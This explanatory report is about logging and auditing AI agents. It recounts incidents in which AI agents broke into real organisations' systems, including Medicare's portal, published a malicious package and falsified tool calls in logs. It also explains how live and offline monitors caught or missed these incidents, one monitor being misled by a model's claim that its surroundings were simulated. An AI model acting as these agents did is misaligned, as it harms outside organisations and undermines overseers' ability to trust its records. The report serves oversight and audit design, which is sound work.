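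Falsified tool calls can mislead live monitors as well as auditors, because both usually assume the recorded call is accurate. The two reports also seem to conflict about which records the tampering reached. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use, while METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

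METR needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of logs. It first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later received 1,196 selected by a broader search. To test the final collection, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also didn't include the time of each action, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked them against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. A timestamp is the first of the twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues want in every log.

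Nobody could have read this much text in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading. About 5% of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the agents reading the logs had lied.

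METR's broad findings, such as the number of messages, are based on records that it could test in several ways. Its accounts of individual agents' reasoning are less certain because the researchers could check only some of them by hand. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope, so its report doesn't confirm OpenAI's claim about the chain-of-thought monitor.

### The Medicare breach

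In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it the next afternoon.

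The agency discovered the breach 84 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, another 29 before it sent the email, and one more before anybody read it. A live alarm could have shortened only the first period. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

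It is unclear whether any monitor was running on the agent in June, or whether one raised an alert. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on coding at the time, so the agent may have run without real-time monitoring. Before it turned to Medicare, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. A monitor that detected this first attempt could have stopped the run before the second, though the published timeline doesn't show how much time passed between them.

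Information Age reports that reviewing the old logs, which total about 50 petabytes, costs more than $500,000 a day and uses around 7,000 graphics processors. The review goes back to November 2025, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models live during training and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the improvement wasn't due to the alarm alone, because OpenAI had also changed its policy and now notifies the affected organisation before it fully understands an incident.

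### Anthropic's search through its own tests

Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

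The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in the July review. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance.

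The office of US Representative Casar points out in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic's account supports this criticism, since the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. One outside system reacted quickly. After a model published a malicious package in PyPI, a public collection of Python software, PyPI's security software removed it in about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

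The July review, a search for runs that might have had internet access, also missed some of them. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and its later assessment describes a fourth incident among them, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to read. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Claude would not have read a harmful run that lacked those signs.

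### Reading the same logs twice

Anthropic changed its assessment of the three original incidents after reviewing them again. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

To test those statements, researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged by an internal research model that stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran that model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so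 the logged outcome had been lucky. The auditors could discover this only by running the model again.

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | caught | caught | caught |
| Cyber classifier from a public model | caught | caught | caught |
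| Claude Code's auto mode | caught | caught | mostly missed |
| New offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning | missed | caught | caught |

Anthropic built the new live monitor after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so it should at least catch these cases. The cyber classifier's success means less than it appears to, because it raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, probably in response to instructions that describe a hacking exercise. It would therefore also have stopped harmless runs of the same exercise. When researchers gave it only the model's actions, it still flagged over 40% of the turns in each run. Anthropic uses neither the cyber classifier nor auto mode in these tests because both flag too much.

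The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated and nobody could be harmed. Auto mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, caught the incident. Ferrando's warning about approvals also applies here, since an agent's claim that its surroundings are fake is not evidence that they are.

A live monitor could have had enough information to detect these incidents, but perhaps not from the transcript alone. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. But Anthropic and its partner both believed that the exercises were sealed off, and a monitor working from the same assumption could have mistaken a real company's website for part of the scenario. A network log would have shown whether a connection left the test environment, regardless of how the model or its monitor interpreted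 the website.

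## Records that an outside auditor can rely on

METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had kept its transcripts and agreed to share them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The bank's loan agent would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The invoice agent probably would not, so the Act wouldn't require its company to keep a log.

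### Duties to log, oversee and report

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Build the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Provider | same |
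| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider | same |
| 26 | Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, keep the logs for at least six months | Deployer | same |
| 72 | Monitor the system after release | Provider | August 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | August 2026 |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires logs that help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use. It lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must at least show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Kekatos and colleagues' twelve fields go much further. Article 12 doesn't mention approvals or protection against tampering.

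The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people in charge of a running system be able to monitor it, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This doesn't amount to a synchronous gate, because a person can press the button after a payment has gone out.

Biometric identification is again the exception, because the deployer may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Other laws can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control. The log must identify these people but need not record when they confirmed the match, so an auditor can't tell from the minimum fields alone whether they did so before the deployer acted.

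Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. The bank can meet the monitoring duty for its loan agent more easily, by following financial rules on internal governance.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

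The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so providers have formally had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The duty probably has little effect yet, because the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 also covers only systems on the EU market, so it probably would not have applied to the test and internal agents behind the 2026 break-ins.

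### Six months of logs

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Article 26 both make an exception where other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August or later, by which time a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted those from January. A rejected loan applicant might also complain after a year.

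The amendment gives the EU's AI Office the power to order a company to retain data, to inspect its premises and copy its records, and to appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that include some systems of financial institutions. The AI Office doesn't have to appoint auditors, and a retention order can't bring back logs that a company has already deleted.

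Illinois SB 315 requires annual outside audits, but an auditor would need the logs themselves to find a payment that was made before it was approved.

### A hash chain with three entries

A log is weak evidence if the company can rewrite it before the auditor arrives. In *Towards Auditable Distributed Systems*, Sorokin (2022) names two building blocks for an auditable system: an append-only log, where people can add entries but not change old ones, and a way to detect changes made anyway.

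A *hash chain* does the second job. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a text, and changing the text almost always changes the hash. In a chain, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. For a toy version, give each kind of event a code (invoice 1, automatic reply 2, approval 3, payment 4) and use this formula:

hash = last two digits of (7 × previous hash + code)

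| Entry | Event | Code | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice arrives | 1 | 00 | 01 |
| 2 | Automatic reply from the manager | 2 | 01 | 09 |
| 3 | Agent orders the payment | 4 | 09 | 67 |

Suppose the company later changes entry 2 to an approval so that the payment looks legitimate. The hash of entry 2 becomes 7 × 1 + 3 = 10, but entry 3 still contains 09, and an auditor who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. The company could also recalculate entry 3, which changes its hash to 7 × 10 + 4 = 74. The chain is then consistent again, and the auditor can detect the change only with an earlier copy of the final hash, 67.

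The auditor therefore needs to receive the final hash regularly, for instance every evening. The company can then rewrite only the current day's entries undetected. The saved hash also reveals whether entries were deleted from the end of the log, which the chain alone would not, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3.

This toy chain has only 100 possible hashes, so anyone could forge it. Real systems apply functions such as SHA-256 to the full text of each entry, and nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

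A hash chain also doesn't prove who wrote an entry. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) acknowledges this about its own hash-linked records, which also reveal tampering only if the storage is trustworthy. Digital signatures help because the program that writes an entry signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But Sorokin points out that anyone who stole all the keys could forge all the evidence. He also warns that a log's operator could show different versions to different people. Two auditors can detect this by comparing their final hashes.

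The overhead seems modest. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) report that their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run and that a compressed record of eight events took up about 1.1 kilobytes. A million such records would take up about 1.1 gigabytes. Rhodes and Kang work for a company in this field. They ran the prototype on a single machine, so the results could differ in a large deployment.

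### Events that are missing or wrong

Hashes protect whatever the system recorded, including any errors. If the crude labeller had originally entered the manager's automatic reply as an approval, the chain would have preserved that error. It would also have preserved the false tool calls that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts, if the agents had written them before the system sealed the entries.

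An auditor also can't use a hash chain to detect an event that was never logged. If the invoice agent writes its own code to contact the bank and the order bypasses the logging software, the log has no entry for the order, but every hash is still correct. Rhodes and Kang's proofs assume what they call *trace completeness*, meaning that every lasting effect has an entry and that the system seals the entry before the effect takes place. To make this condition more likely to hold, they give the credentials for changing outside systems to a single component, so the agent can't make a payment by another route. They don't claim that their guarantees are stronger than these controls.

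An outside auditor can check whether a log is complete by comparing it with records that the company doesn't control. If the bank's statement shows 41 payments and the agent's log shows 40, the log is missing one, even if its chain is sound. This works for payments because the bank keeps its own books. When an agent reads confidential files on the company's own server, there may be no second record.

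### Who authorised the action

Even an intact log may not show whether anyone had permitted an action. A companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists traceable identity and auditability as separate principles for managing agents.

In Rhodes and Kang's scheme, every entry that records an effect points to an earlier entry in which a gate allowed it. A checker looks up that decision, verifies its signature, and tests whether the action was within the permitted scope and whether the underlying permission was still valid at the time. If a manager withdraws a permission at noon, a payment made at 11:00 remains authorised, but one made at 13:00 isn't.

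Permission often passes through several people or agents. Suppose a manager who may approve payments up to $50,000 gives a task to a planning agent with a limit of $20,000, which then uses a payment agent that may pay only registered suppliers. A log that names only the payment agent doesn't show the $20,000 limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes recording the whole chain and allowing only what every link permits. Here, the payment agent could make payments of up to $20,000 to registered suppliers.

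### A checker written separately

An auditor who checks the log with the company's own monitor will repeat any mistakes caused by the monitor's bugs. A separate program doesn't have to keep up with a running agent, so it can be much simpler than the monitor and short enough for a person to read in full. For the invoice log, it could recalculate the hashes, look up the authorisation for each payment and check which came first.

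Zhu and Wang wrote a trace checker separately from the mechanism that authorises their agents' actions. In another test, they ran 32 cases with 258 tool calls through two publicly available systems for executing tools, and the decisions and chained records matched in every case. This is good evidence against simple programming errors, but weaker evidence that the rules are right, since the same researchers defined them.

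A separate checker also needs enough information. One of the mechanisms that Zhu and Wang used for comparison judged the sequence of actions. It blocked every sequence that broke the rules but let through all the operations in 11 other cases. The violations in those cases lay in details outside the sequence, such as whether the agent had relied on outdated information, so rewriting the checker in another language would not have helped.

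To catch labelling errors as well, the auditor needs the original messages, with whatever personal data they contain.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

A shop customer who asks for their data to be deleted may appear in hundreds of log entries. Deleting their name from an append-only log breaks the hash chain, just as a forgery would, but keeping it may violate privacy law. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law requires something else.

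One technical compromise is to store the message in a separate database and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the message without changing any entry. An auditor can still confirm that an event took place at that point, but can no longer read the message or relabel it. Rhodes and Kang's scheme has the same limit, since nobody can replay a step without the outside data that the agent received.

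A hash alone may not hide the data. If the hash is calculated from a nine-digit customer number, an ordinary computer can try all billion possibilities in minutes. The company can prevent this by combining the number with a long random value before hashing it, and deleting that value when it deletes the message.

Audits for discrimination have the opposite problem, because they can require more personal data than the system uses. To check whether its loan agent treats ethnic groups equally, a bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Under the 2026 amendment, an exception for detecting and correcting bias also covers deployers such as the bank, where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

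### Conclusions from an incomplete log

An auditor can still use a log with deleted messages or missing entries. In *Policy Auditing over Incomplete Logs* (2011), Garg, Jia and Datta present an algorithm that checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the unchecked part as a shorter rule. This resembles progression in TRAC, but here parts of a rule can remain unchecked because of gaps in the records as well as because they depend on future events.

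Suppose every payment needs the manager's approval, and either the supplier must be in the register or a director must sign:

approved ∧ (registered ∨ signed)

| Payment | approved | registered | signed | Left to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | unknown | nothing, satisfied |
| B | false | true | unknown | nothing, violated |
| C | true | false | unknown | signed |
| D | unknown | true | unknown | approved |

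Five of the twelve facts are unknown, but only two matter. The auditor can ask the director about payment C and the manager about payment D, then run the algorithm again on what is left. Garg and colleagues showed that their logic can express all 84 clauses on disclosing patient data in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. They tested the algorithm on simulated logs, so the results don't show how many questions a real hospital's records would leave unanswered.

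The method depends on distinguishing "false" from "unknown". A missing approval entry means "false" only if the approval log is complete. If the approval system was down that morning, the right value is "unknown", and reporting payment B as a violation would be premature. Some conclusions hold even if the records have gaps. If the company forbids all payments to a certain supplier, one genuine entry for such a payment proves a violation, whatever other entries are missing.

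Tallam argues informally, without proof, that partial evidence can also put a bound on what a system could have done. One way to get such a bound is from a limit that somebody else enforces. Suppose two hours of the invoice agent's log are missing, the rest of that day's log shows one payment of $12,400, and the bank caps the agent's account at $20,000 a day. Then the agent can have made at most $7,600 in payments from that account during the missing hours.
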